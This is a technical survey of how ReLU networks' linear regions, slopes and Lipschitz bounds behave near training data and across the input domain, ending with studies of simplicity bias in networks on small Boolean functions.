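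Zhu and colleagues trained networks with two or three hidden layers to distinguish the digits 0 and 4, using 1,000 MNIST images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. They computed the limit for spheres of radius 0.4 around four sets of 1,000 points: the training images, test images, random images with each pixel drawn from its range in the training images, and random images whose pixels could have any brightness.

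The average limit around each of the four sets fell for the first several passes through the training data and then rose. The trend was clearer at training and test images than at random ones. In Zhu and colleagues' results, boundaries moved away from the training points early in training and later came closer again, though their abstract emphasizes the move away. They also report that spheres around training images tended to contain more regions than spheres elsewhere.

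The length of training probably explains why this looks like the opposite of region migration. Zhu and colleagues stopped after 20 passes through the data, while the MNIST experiment of Humayun and colleagues ran for about 20,000. A run that ends before the second fall should show a fall followed by a rise, with the most regions around training images. The two studies used different optimizers and network sizes, so the match is only approximate.

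Both studies compared separate points. In *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, Tiwari and Konidaris instead counted the regions along whole curves by solving for the places where each unit switches. They first trained networks with 26 hidden units to fit a wave along each of two curves in the plane, a circle and a tractrix, which has a sharp cusp. The number of regions stayed close to 26 throughout training and was somewhat higher on the tractrix than on the circle.

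They then placed the circle in spaces of increasing dimension. The count remained proportional to the number of units and did not grow with the number of inputs. This agrees with an upper bound they prove for randomly initialized networks. On a data manifold, the expected density of region boundaries is at most the number of units times a factor that depends on the slopes inside the network, the spread of its biases and the shape of the manifold. A data manifold can therefore cross a modest number of regions even when the surrounding space contains vastly more.

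For a more realistic case, Tiwari and Konidaris trained a small ReLU network on MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art, each randomly labeled 0 or 1. To move along the manifold of faces, they used StyleGAN, a network that generates an image from a list of numbers. They took 100 evenly spaced steps between two such lists and joined the resulting images into a path of plausible faces. For comparison, they drew a straight line in pixel space between the first and last images, where the intermediate images are blends of the two faces. The density of linear regions was significantly lower on the path of faces than on the straight line.

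This agrees with the ellipse experiment of Novak and colleagues. But if density here means regions per unit of length, the path of faces has a lower density partly because it is longer, even if the network treats faces no differently from blends. Both routes connect the same two images, so any unit that is on at one end and off at the other must switch at least once on either route, and the longer path spreads those switches out. The labels were also random, so the experiment is about memorization and can't connect region density with accuracy on new images.

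### From few boundaries to small slopes

None of these counts explains why having fewer boundaries near the data should make a network harder to fool. Patel and Montúfar offer a partial explanation. They show that their version of local complexity, which averages over the data and over small shifts of the biases, is approximately

LC ≈ Σ_i E[ ‖∇z_i(x)‖ · ρ_i(z_i(x)) ],

where the sum runs over all units that affect the output at x. Here z_i(x) is the value that unit i compares with its threshold, and ρ_i is the probability density of that randomly shifted threshold.

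In one dimension, a unit with z = wx and threshold b switches at x = b/w. If b is random, the expected number of switches per unit length at x is |w| times the density of b at wx. A unit therefore contributes most where its value changes quickly and is close to its threshold.

The link to the slope of the whole network then takes two steps. Let TV (for total variation) be the average of ‖∇f(x)‖ over the data distribution, and let C_l be the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after layer l. By the chain rule, the slope of f at x is at most C_l times the sum of the slopes of the units in layer l. Adding this up over L layers gives

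L · TV ≤ max C_l · Σ_i E‖∇z_i(x)‖.

The formula for local complexity also implies that LC is at least a constant c times the sum on the right, apart from correction terms that are usually small. Combining the two gives, roughly,

TV ≤ max C_l · LC / (L · c).

A low density of boundaries near the data implies a low average slope there, but only if the later layers are not too steep. The constants C_l are worst cases over all possible inputs to those layers, including inputs that no data would produce. If these constants grow during training, a fall in local complexity does not guarantee a fall in slope.

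Patel and Montúfar repeated the MNIST experiment with a network of the same shape but with starting weights twice the usual size. Local complexity and average slope both dropped late in training, as adversarial robustness increased. At other starting scales, the relationship was more complicated, which they attribute to changes in the Lipschitz constants.

A low average slope guarantees robustness only under strict conditions. Patel and Montúfar prove the guarantee for functions of one variable. Suppose the predicted class changes when f falls below zero. If f(x) exceeds γ at some point x, and the data density is at least c′ everywhere within a distance ε of x, then f must drop by more than γ to change the class within that distance. Such a drop adds more than c′γ to the average slope, so if the average slope is at most c′γ, there is no adversarial example within ε of x. The argument fails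 for functions of two or more variables, because a deep but very narrow dip can add almost nothing to the average slope.

Two other results may help explain the late drop in local complexity. First, local complexity must be low if the features in each layer respond to only a few directions of change in the input and the units' slopes are bounded. Second, the size of the weights limits it, and in experiments it was typically lower in networks trained with stronger *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. However, Humayun and colleagues found that strong weight decay lowered the peak of local complexity but could delay or remove the second fall, so it may affect the final level and the timing differently.

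The theory doesn't yet include a bound on the error for new data of the same kind. Patel and Montúfar expect networks with simple region structure to generalize well, but they leave the proof to future work.

### Regions that hardly change the function

A more basic objection is that the number of regions may not measure nonlinearity. Adding 0.001 · ReLU(x − 0.5) to the ramp gives it four regions instead of three, but its graph looks the same. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba et al.) tests how often this matters in practice.

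The researchers compared region density with a second measure, the *absolute deviation*. For a straight path between two inputs, this is the area between the graph of the network's output along the path and the straight line connecting the outputs at its ends. For the ramp on the path from −1 to 2, the straight line is (x + 1)/3 and the area is 1/2. The extra unit adds a region but changes this area by less than 0.001.

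They measured region density and deviation along 1,024 closed paths, each made by shifting a CIFAR-10 training image around a small circle. They trained a VGG8 and a ResNet18 with different shares of wrong labels, which force a network to learn a more irregular function. Compared with clean labels, noisy labels increased the deviation on at least 99 per cent of the paths in both networks. They increased region density on 78 to 100 per cent of the paths in the ResNet18 but on almost none in the VGG8. Across all settings, the rank correlation between density and deviation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27.

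The two measures differed even more clearly as network width varied. In a double-descent experiment on ResNet18s with a fifth of the labels wrong, the deviation peaked at the same width as the test error and then fell with it, while region density kept rising. Beyond that peak, the functions computed on neighbouring regions must therefore have become more similar as width increased.

This is a serious problem when comparing different networks or tasks, but less so for region migration, where researchers follow a single network over time. When the researchers compared each trained network with its own starting state, density detected the extra nonlinearity on 79 to 100 per cent of the paths. The SplineCam slices also include the slope in each region, and the slopes were largest where the regions were densest. But a fall in local complexity near the data is not enough to show that the function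 became more linear there. That needs a second measure, such as the average slope that Patel and Montúfar tracked.

### Batch normalization and massive activations

The word "always" in the title of Humayun and colleagues has an important exception. They left *batch normalization* out of their main experiments, although almost all high-performing networks of the kind they study use it. For each unit, it replaces the usual value before the ReLU with

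γ(w·z − μ)/σ + β,

where z is the input to the layer, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of w·z over the current batch of training examples, and γ and β are learned.

When β is zero, as it usually is at the start of training, the unit switches where w·z = μ. Among all parallel boundaries, this one has the smallest average squared distance to the examples in the batch. Batch normalization therefore moves region boundaries towards the training data, while region migration moves them away. Learning can move the boundary back out by changing β, but it has to start from this position.

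In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, adding batch normalization raised local complexity and removed its first fall. The later fall was weaker, and the late gain in adversarial accuracy either disappeared or came much later. In a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity at test images kept rising, with no sign of migration. Since networks with batch normalization are often very accurate on ordinary test images, sparse boundaries near the data can't be necessary for in-distribution generalization.

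Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a mechanism for migration in networks that do show it. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, they connect it with *massive activations*, a handful of values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The distance from a layer's input z to the boundary of a unit with weights w and bias b is |w·z + b|/‖w‖. As one entry of z becomes very large, so does this distance for every unit that gives the entry enough weight, which leaves the input deep inside a large linear region. They prove this for whole networks under the strong assumption that one entry dominates in every layer and every unit gives it enough weight.

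To test the idea, they set the largest activations to zero in trained networks and compared the effect with zeroing the same number at random. The networks included a small GPT trained on Shakespeare and a small vision transformer (ViT):

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Answers unchanged by attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
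| GPT | 4 at random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 at random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |

Removing the massive activations brought the boundaries between linear regions back towards the data, which supports a causal link between these activations and local complexity. Their link with robustness is less certain, because removing them also reduced ordinary accuracy, and a damaged network may be easier to fool for other reasons.

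Massive activations might also help explain why local complexity falls at random points. Earlier work that Fahradyan and colleagues cite found that these activations are typically almost the same for every input. If so, they would push random inputs, as well as real images, away from the boundaries. This can't be the full explanation for the original MNIST network, which had no residual connections (links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged). Fahradyan and colleagues found that without those links, massive activations still appear in early layers but mostly don't reach later ones.

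### Whether the total number of regions falls

Migration alone would leave the total number of regions unchanged. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) make the stronger claim that the total also falls. They divide training into a fast phase of fitting the data and a slow phase of compression. In their review of earlier work, they state that local complexity summed over the input space keeps decreasing after the training error reaches zero. The probe averages of Humayun and colleagues are consistent with this claim, but they would also be consistent with a constant total if regions had moved to places the probes don't cover. It is also unclear how to define the total over an unbounded domain.

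De Mello Koch and Ghosh measured a different quantity, the mutual information between a network's inputs and its hidden layers, in transformers that learn division modulo 96 and the multiplication table of a group of permutations. This information began to fall at about the same time as the late improvement in test accuracy began.

They also describe a measure from earlier work that is meant to capture the number of regions across the domain, the *linear mapping number*. It starts from a table with one row and one column for each sampled input. An entry is close to 1 if the network treats the two inputs as parts of the same linear relationship, and close to 0 if it does not. If λ̃_i are the absolute eigenvalues of this table, rescaled to add up to 1, the measure is

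LMN = 2^S, with S = −Σ_i λ̃_i log₂ λ̃_i.

Suppose the entries are exactly 1 within a linear region and 0 between regions. Four samples in one region give an LMN of 1, and four samples split evenly between two regions give 2. If three samples fall in one region and one in the other, the rescaled eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the LMN is about 1.75. Each region counts according to its share of the samples, and a region without samples doesn't count. If new regions form in a thin band that the samples miss, the LMN can therefore fall while the number of regions in the domain rises.

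## The steepest slope near the data and over the whole domain

An average over sampled inputs gives almost no weight to a thin band, however steep the function is inside it. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, so a single steep spot can determine it. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* cites a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method for all networks is unlikely to exist.

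In that paper, Khromov and Singh make the strongest case for measuring only near the data. They argue that the steepest slope at the training points is close to the steepest slope anywhere around the data. In one small example, it is also close to the steepest slope in the whole domain.

### A lower and an upper bound

For a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L and Lipschitz constant C, Khromov and Singh use the bounds

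max ‖J(x)‖₂ over training inputs x ≤ C ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂.

Here ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. The Frobenius norm of a Jacobian is at least its spectral norm and, for a function with k outputs, at most √k times the spectral norm.

The lower bound holds because C is the largest value of ‖J(x)‖₂ over the whole domain, which includes the training points. The upper bound holds because each layer multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most the layer's spectral norm. The biases don't change this distance because they shift both inputs equally, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart.

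The effective Lipschitz constant, Khromov and Singh's term for the steepest slope on and near the training support, lies between the two bounds. Their main claim is that the lower bound is close to this constant, which could be far below C.

The ramp r(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows how both bounds can be loose. Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the upper bound is 2, while the true constant is 1. If the training points are −1 and 2, the lower bound is 0, because both points lie on flat parts. Comparing the outputs at the two points would give a better lower bound of 1/3. Khromov and Singh decided against such comparisons because n points require about n² of them, and because the comparisons gave a weaker bound than the slopes did for a trained network (8.8 against 19.4). The lower bound is therefore useful only if some training points lie where the function is steep.

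### Forty-five points in a square

To compare the bounds with the true steepest slope, Khromov and Singh needed a domain small enough to search. They drew 15 points from each of three overlapping normal distributions in the plane and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified all 45 points correctly. They then measured the slope at a million points throughout the square [−5, 5]².

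| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Steepest slope at the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Steepest slope at a million points in the square | 144.2 |
| Product of the layer norms | 389.1 |

The lower bound is only 6 per cent below the steepest slope in the square, while the upper bound is 2.7 times too high. The function is steepest near the decision boundary, as in the networks where Humayun and colleagues observed region migration. Because the classes overlap, some training points lie among points of another class, and the network has to bend its decision boundary around them. This overlap makes the lower bound more accurate. If the classes were well separated, all the training points might lie where the function is flat, as they do for the ramp.

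The network also has no biases, which makes the problem easier. Multiplying an input by a positive number then multiplies every unit's value by the same number, so no unit switches and the slope depends only on the input's direction from the origin. Khromov and Singh also searched the larger square [−10, 10]² and again found 144.2, but this adds no evidence because both squares contain every direction.

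So the 45 training points only had to cover a circle of directions. If they were evenly spaced, every direction would be within 4 degrees of one of them. In 40 dimensions, the same coverage would take more than 10⁴⁵ points. Khromov and Singh use MNIST1D, a small dataset modelled on MNIST, for many of their experiments. It has 40 numbers per input and 4,000 training examples. Success in the plane is therefore weak evidence about the whole domain of a realistic network.

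### Blends, attacks and noise

For larger networks, the researchers could only measure the slope at more points. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units on MNIST1D and measured its slope at about a million inputs: the training and test examples, and blends λx + (1 − λ)x′ of two examples. The steepest slope they found was much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound.

The bounds were much further apart for a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, and the gap eventually grew to about 40 orders of magnitude. This gap mainly reflects how loose the upper bound is for deep networks. Overestimating the stretch by a factor of 6.3 per layer compounds to a factor of 10⁴⁰ over 50 layers. We can't infer from the size of the gap where the true constant lies between the bounds.

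Khromov and Singh therefore looked for steeper places between images, using a smaller ResNet18. They took the 1,000 ImageNet training images with the steepest slopes and averaged them in pairs. Slopes at these averaged images were higher than at the training images, but less than twice as high.

This is good evidence about the space between images. But all the blends of 1,000 images lie in a flat set of at most 999 dimensions, while the input domain has 150,528. Every blend also lies between the images it combines, so the blends give no information about inputs further out.

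The steepest slope found also rises with the number of images sampled. For the ResNet18, it averaged 220 over random sets of 50,000 training images and 249 over sets of 200,000, and it was about 279 over the full training set of 1.2 million. The ResNet50 estimate used 200,000 images, so it may be somewhat low even as a maximum over the training set. This error is negligible next to the gap between the bounds, but the increase with sample size shows that a few rare images determine the result.

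Two further checks moved the probes off the training examples:

- **Adversarial images.** For six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Khromov and Singh moved every training image by a distance of up to 0.5 in a direction that raised the loss. The steepest slope changed by between −6 and +4 per cent.
- **Noisy inputs.** They added Gaussian noise to MNIST1D examples to represent out-of-distribution data. The steepest slope again changed little.

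Both results support the claim about the neighbourhood of the data, but neither is a strong test of the rest of the domain. The attack is designed to find inputs that produce wrong answers, and the function need not be steepest at those inputs. A harder test would move each input in a direction that increases the slope. The noise tests only one kind of distribution shift.

Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant when their inputs are unbounded, which is why Khromov and Singh give no upper bound for a vision transformer. The largest slope at any finite set of inputs is finite, so measurements at the data cannot approximate the constant for the whole domain of such a layer.

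### Guarantees for small neighbourhoods

Samples can only give a lower bound on the steepest slope near an image. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, compute an upper bound that holds for every point in a small box around the image. Like Zhu and colleagues, they first find the ReLUs that stay on or stay off throughout the box, so their derivatives are fixed at 1 or 0. The derivatives of the other ReLUs could be either, so the algorithm carries limits that cover both cases back through the layers. If time allows, it splits one of these units into its on and off cases and bounds each separately.

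The results below are averages over 100 test images. The slopes measure the largest change in any output relative to the largest change in any input, so they aren't comparable with those of Khromov and Singh.

| Data and network | Product of layer norms | Guaranteed bound near test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 397 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 5,459 |
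| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 25,096 |

The function's steepest slope near these images is therefore far below the product of layer norms. The two bounds differ because the product ignores how the layers interact, and because it must also hold for distant inputs, where the function may be steeper. We can't tell from these figures how much each reason contributes to the gap.

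### Averages and maxima

Khromov and Singh's result seems to conflict with Novak and colleagues' ellipse experiment, in which sensitivity dropped sharply near training images and rose between them. If the function is flatter at the training images, we would expect slopes measured there to underestimate its steepest slope.

One reason is that an average and a maximum can behave differently. Suppose the function has slope 1 at 99 of 100 training images and slope 100 at the last, which is close to the decision boundary. Suppose also that it has slope 100 along a tenth of a path between images and slope 1 along the rest. The average slope is 1.99 at the images and 10.9 on the path, but the maximum is 100 in both places, so a single image in the steep band is enough for the lower bound to succeed.

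Khromov and Singh found that in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, most training images had fairly low slopes and a few had very high ones. In a ResNet20, misclassified images were more likely to have high slopes, but the correlation between slope and loss was only 0.03, and the maximum slope was similar for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

The two teams also measured the slopes of different outputs. Novak and colleagues differentiated the class probabilities, which are almost flat wherever a network is confident, while Khromov and Singh differentiated the scores before the softmax. When Khromov and Singh added the softmax to a network trained on MNIST1D, the steepest slope at the training points became much smaller. If a network is confident about every training image, the steepest slope of its probabilities at those images can be far below the steepest slope at the decision boundary,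 even if its scores are equally steep in both places. Measuring only at the training points is therefore easier to justify for scores than for probabilities.

Training time may also matter. In Khromov and Singh's runs, both the maximum and the average slope at the training points rose and then levelled off. Patel and Montúfar saw the average fall late in training, but their network had enlarged starting weights. If region migration moved the steep band away from every training image, the lower bound would fall too, even if the function had not become flatter elsewhere.

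The steepest slope near the data may be enough to predict accuracy on new data of the same kind. In convolutional networks of increasing width trained on CIFAR-100, both bounds and the average slope rose and fell with the test loss, so this result doesn't show which region matters. A more direct experiment added the steepest slope at the training points to the training loss as a penalty. This lowered the test loss of a fully connected network on MNIST1D, although the product of layer norms, an upper bound on the slope over the whole domain, hardly changed. This is a single small experiment, but it suggests that a network can improve on new data without lowering that bound.

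### Reading the slope from the first layer's bias

Khromov and Singh had to compute a Jacobian for every image, which for ImageNet takes almost as much computation as training the network. Loukas and colleagues show that some of the same information is already available during ordinary training, from the bias b₁ of the first layer.

The first layer computes W₁x + b₁, so changing the bias affects the rest of the network in the same way as changing W₁x. For a network with one output, the chain rule gives

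∇f(x)ᵀ = (∂f/∂b₁)ᵀ W₁.

Stochastic gradient descent with one example per step changes b₁ by the learning rate α, times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, times ∂f/∂b₁. Let e be the absolute value of the loss derivative, which measures how wrong the output is. Dividing the length of the update by αe leaves ‖∂f/∂b₁‖, and therefore

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖change in b₁‖ / (αe).

If this normalized change stays below φ late in training and ‖W₁‖₂ stays below β, the probability that the slope is at most βφ at every training point approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. This bound does not depend explicitly on depth, unlike the product of layer norms, which reaches 1,024 for ten layers of norm 2.

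Biases can move even where the function is flat. At x = 2, both units of the ramp are on, and the derivatives of the output with respect to their biases are 1 and −1. Any error at this point will therefore move the biases, although the slope there is zero because the two units' contributions to it cancel.

Loukas and colleagues tested the connection on two tasks. In one, a fully connected network learned sine waves of increasing frequency from 100 points. In the other, a convolutional network learned to tell dogs from aeroplanes with up to 60 per cent of the labels corrupted. In both tasks, the total normalized movement of the bias was larger when the function was more complicated, and larger movement was associated with higher test loss.

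### Slopes in regions without data

Bias updates reveal slopes only in linear regions that contain training points. Loukas and colleagues extend the bound to some regions without any in their Theorem 2.

The idea is to describe a ReLU network by its paths. A path takes one unit from each hidden layer, and it is active at an input if all its units are on. The gradient of the output is the sum of the contributions of all active paths, and each contribution depends only on the weights. Let s(x) be the list with a 1 for every path that is active at x and a 0 for every other path. If we can write the list for an empty region as a combination of the lists at training points,

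s(x) = a₁ s(x₁) + a₂ s(x₂) + … ,

then the gradient is the same combination of the gradients at those points. The slope at x is therefore at most

|a₁| ‖∇f(x₁)‖ + |a₂| ‖∇f(x₂)‖ + … ,

and the bias updates limit every term.

For example, take f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are now the two coordinates of the input. Suppose only the first unit is on at one training point and only the second is on at another. The slope is 1 at both points. In the quadrant where both units are on, the list is the sum of the two training lists, so the slope there is at most 2, and its exact value is √2.

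The theorem assumes that, after some point in training, the on-off pattern at each training point stays fixed and the slope there varies by at most a factor of 1 + γ, which multiplies the bound. For a classifier that ends in a sigmoid, the bound is also multiplied by 0.25/(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the smallest distance of any sampled output from 0 or 1. If that distance is 0.01, this factor is about 25, because the slope of a confident output gives little information about the slope of the score before the sigmoid.

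The most restrictive condition is that the training points' lists must combine to give the list for any region the bound covers. With training points at −1 and 2, the lists for the ramp are (0, 0) and (1, 1). No combination of them gives (1, 0), the list for the steep middle region, so the theorem gives no bound there. It should not give one, because the slope is 0 at both training points and 1 in the middle. Covering every possible list requires at least as many training points as there are paths. A network with three hidden layers of 200 units has eight million paths, and each further layer of 200 units multiplies that number by 200.

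### What generalization bounds need from each region

A new image usually differs from every training image, so a bound on test error needs some control over the function between training images. Loukas and colleagues point out that small regions without training points probably lie right next to the regions that contain them.

The paper uses *Dropout*, a training method that switches off units at random, to learn about these empty regions. Switching off some units at a training point reveals the slope of the function with fewer active paths, so the bias updates carry information about activation patterns that no training point has by itself. The theorem covers a variant that drops each unit with probability 1/2 at the end of the forward pass, whereas ordinary Dropout drops units during the pass. The theorem also requires every path used by any input on the data manifold to be active for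 at least one training point. This condition is much weaker than the one in Theorem 2, and a single training point could satisfy it.

Under these and some further conditions, the slope is bounded over the whole domain, and the gap between training and test error is at most of order

√((K + log(1/δ)) / N),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here N is the number of training examples and K is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the data manifold. The radius shrinks as the normalized bias updates grow, because a steeper function can change its answer over a shorter distance. For a manifold of dimension 10, halving r multiplies K by up to about 1,000. The error bound therefore needs new inputs only from the data manifold, although the proof gets there through a slope bound for the entire domain.

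In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that does not depend on the function's behavior in regions without data. They study regression with a squared loss and a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on the parameters θ. Their Jacobian contains derivatives with respect to the parameters, not the inputs. For each training input x_i, the vector g_i = ∇_θ f(x_i; θ) gives the rate at which the prediction at x_i changes with each parameter.

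Their proof asks how much a prediction changes when one training response changes. At a local minimum of the penalized loss, increasing the response at x_k slightly moves the parameters at the rate

(1/n) H⁻¹ g_k,

where n is the number of training examples and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalized loss. The resulting change in the prediction at x_i is this vector's dot product with g_i. Only vectors at the training inputs appear. Let G be the average of g_i g_iᵀ. The total effect then depends on the *effective dimension*,

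d = tr((H⁻¹G)²).

For a model that is linear in its parameters, d is the sum of (m/(m + λ))² over the eigenvalues m of G. With eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the terms are about 0.98, 0.83 and 0.01. The model has three parameters but an effective dimension of only 1.8, because the penalty almost eliminates the third direction. Kharel and colleagues prove that the expected generalization gap is at most of order √(d/n), or d/n when the training error is close to zero.

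For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they relate d to linear regions. d is small if the vectors g_i form a few tight clusters. Within a linear region, g changes smoothly with the input, so a few clusters are enough if the data occupy few regions and g varies little inside each. Regions without data don't affect d. In one experiment, a network with 51,712 parameters had orders of magnitude fewer occupied regions than parameters. The bound also stayed fairly close to the observed generalization gaps on synthetic and real data. This partly solves the problem that Patel and Montúfar left open, of deriving a generalization bound from the complexity of linear regions.

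But the bound does not depend on empty regions only because Kharel and colleagues keep the training inputs fixed and draw new noise for the responses, as if a doctor measured the same patients again and got slightly different readings. The function is therefore tested only at the training inputs. This is narrower than in-distribution generalization, where the inputs are new too. Some of those inputs would fall into regions that had been empty, and the bound would have to account for them. Kharel and colleagues say that their sensitivity argument does not carry over directly to that case.

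## Networks measured over every possible input

Every measurement so far has covered only part of the input domain, so the function could behave differently in the rest. Small Boolean functions avoid this problem. A network with seven input bits and one yes-or-no output has 128 possible inputs and gives each a 0 or a 1. Listing these outputs in a fixed order gives a string of 128 digits that describes the function completely. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

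Researchers at Oxford have used these strings to study which functions networks compute before training and whether this helps explain how well they generalize afterwards.

### Scoring a full list of outputs

The ideal measure of a string's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this for every string, so researchers use substitutes. The most common one here is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct pieces that appear in a string (Pointing, 2024, *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*). A string scores low if most of it repeats earlier parts.

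To calculate it, read the string from left to right and cut it into words, ending each word as soon as it can no longer be copied from earlier in the string. The last word may be a copy, because the string runs out. With three input bits in the order 000, 001, 010, …, 111, three functions give:

| Function | Outputs | Words | Number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 00000000 | 0 · 0000000 | 2 |
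| Last bit | 01010101 | 0 · 1 · 010101 | 3 |
| Parity | 01101001 | 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1 | 5 |

In the first row, everything after the first 0 is a single word because we can keep copying the previous digit. In the third row, the third word is 10 because 1 has occurred before but 10 has not. Published scores are rescaled versions of this word count.

The measure has two weaknesses. The word count does not reflect the low Kolmogorov complexity of parity, which a very short program can compute. The count also depends on the order of the inputs. If the four inputs with an even number of ones come first, the outputs of parity become 00001111, which has only three words.

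### Random networks on seven bits

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew random parameters for a ReLU network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, and recorded the resulting function. They repeated this up to 10¹⁰ times. Some functions appeared many times, though if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. All the frequent ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The results were similar whether the parameters came from a normal or a uniform distribution.

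When they ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸),

a formula with no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1 per cent. If it holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. But a sample of 10¹⁰ can't reveal functions much rarer than one in 10¹⁰, so the direct evidence covers only about eight of those orders, and the rest is extrapolation.

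The theoretical argument uses a bound from a 2018 paper by Dingle, Camargo and Louis:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is a computable estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound applies when the rule that turns parameters into functions is itself simple and many parameter settings give the same function. It limits how common a complex function can be, but it does not prove that any function is more common than another. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, also note that the rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and that nobody fully understands why the bound works so well with computable estimates.

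Valle-Pérez and colleagues then trained the network on target functions of different complexity. Its error on inputs it had not been trained on rose with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the target, and it generalized very poorly on random functions.

### Regular functions and unbalanced functions

Part of this bias could be fairly trivial. A string that is nearly all zeros is easy to compress, so a network that nearly always gives the same answer will look simple. Mingard and colleagues say such functions have low *entropy*, and proved that even the most basic network favours them.

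Their network is a perceptron without a bias, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its n input bits is positive and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of the 2ⁿ possible inputs for which it outputs 1. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

We can see why with two inputs and weights of size 3 and 1. The weights (3, 1) give a positive sum for three of the four possible inputs, (3, −1) for two, (−3, 1) for one, and (−3, −1) for none. The four choices of signs are equally likely, so each value of t from 0 to 3 is too. The proof extends this to weights of any size and any number of inputs.

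With seven inputs, the perceptron therefore outputs 0 everywhere with probability 1/128. If 128 coin flips decided the outputs, this probability would be 2⁻¹²⁸. The values t = 1 and t = 64 also have probability 1/128 each. A perceptron can compute exactly seven functions with t = 1 and far more with t = 64, so each function with t = 64 is much less likely on average.

Low entropy accounts for only part of the bias. The function that returns the last bit of its input has high entropy, because it outputs as many ones as zeros, but its outputs, 0101…, are very regular. Among perceptron functions with the same t, Mingard and colleagues often found a further preference for those with low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

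Pointing shows that the distinction matters for generalization in quantum neural networks, which encode each input in a quantum circuit with adjustable parameters. Two of the encodings she studied biased networks towards unbalanced functions but not towards regular ones, and these networks made many errors on targets such as 0101…. One of the two encodings also favoured parity, which has high Lempel-Ziv complexity, and networks with that encoding learned parity well. A network therefore generalizes well if its bias suits the target, whether or not the target is simple.

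### Weakening the bias on purpose

The bias of ReLU networks towards simple functions hardly changes with the size of their random weights, so these experiments could not rule out that some other property of the networks explains their success. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied this bias by replacing the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. As the standard deviation σ of the weights grows, tanh networks enter a chaotic regime and the bias weakens.

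The experiments used networks with ten layers of 40 units and values of σ from 1 to 8. Each network was trained to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with σ = 8 made far more errors than networks with σ = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data does no better than chance on any target.

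Even with σ = 8, the bias is enormous by ordinary standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This isn't enough, because complex functions are so much more numerous. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to

2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K).

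If α = 1, the two effects cancel and a random network is equally likely to have any level of complexity. If α = 0.8, a particular function of complexity 100 is 2⁶⁴ times less likely than one of complexity 20, but the network is 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times more likely to compute some function of complexity 100 than some function of complexity 20. In the experiments, the distribution over complexity was nearly flat for σ = 1 and strongly skewed towards complex functions for σ = 8.

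The researchers then used these distributions to predict the result of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random training examples. If it is wrong on a tenth of them, the probability of fitting 64 examples is only 0.12 per cent. For each level of complexity, the researchers multiplied its probability in untrained networks by the average of (1 − ε)^m over the five most accurate functions they had found at that level. The predictions closely matched the complexity of trained networks for both values of σ. This is good evidence that the bias of the untrained network carries over into training, at least in this small system.

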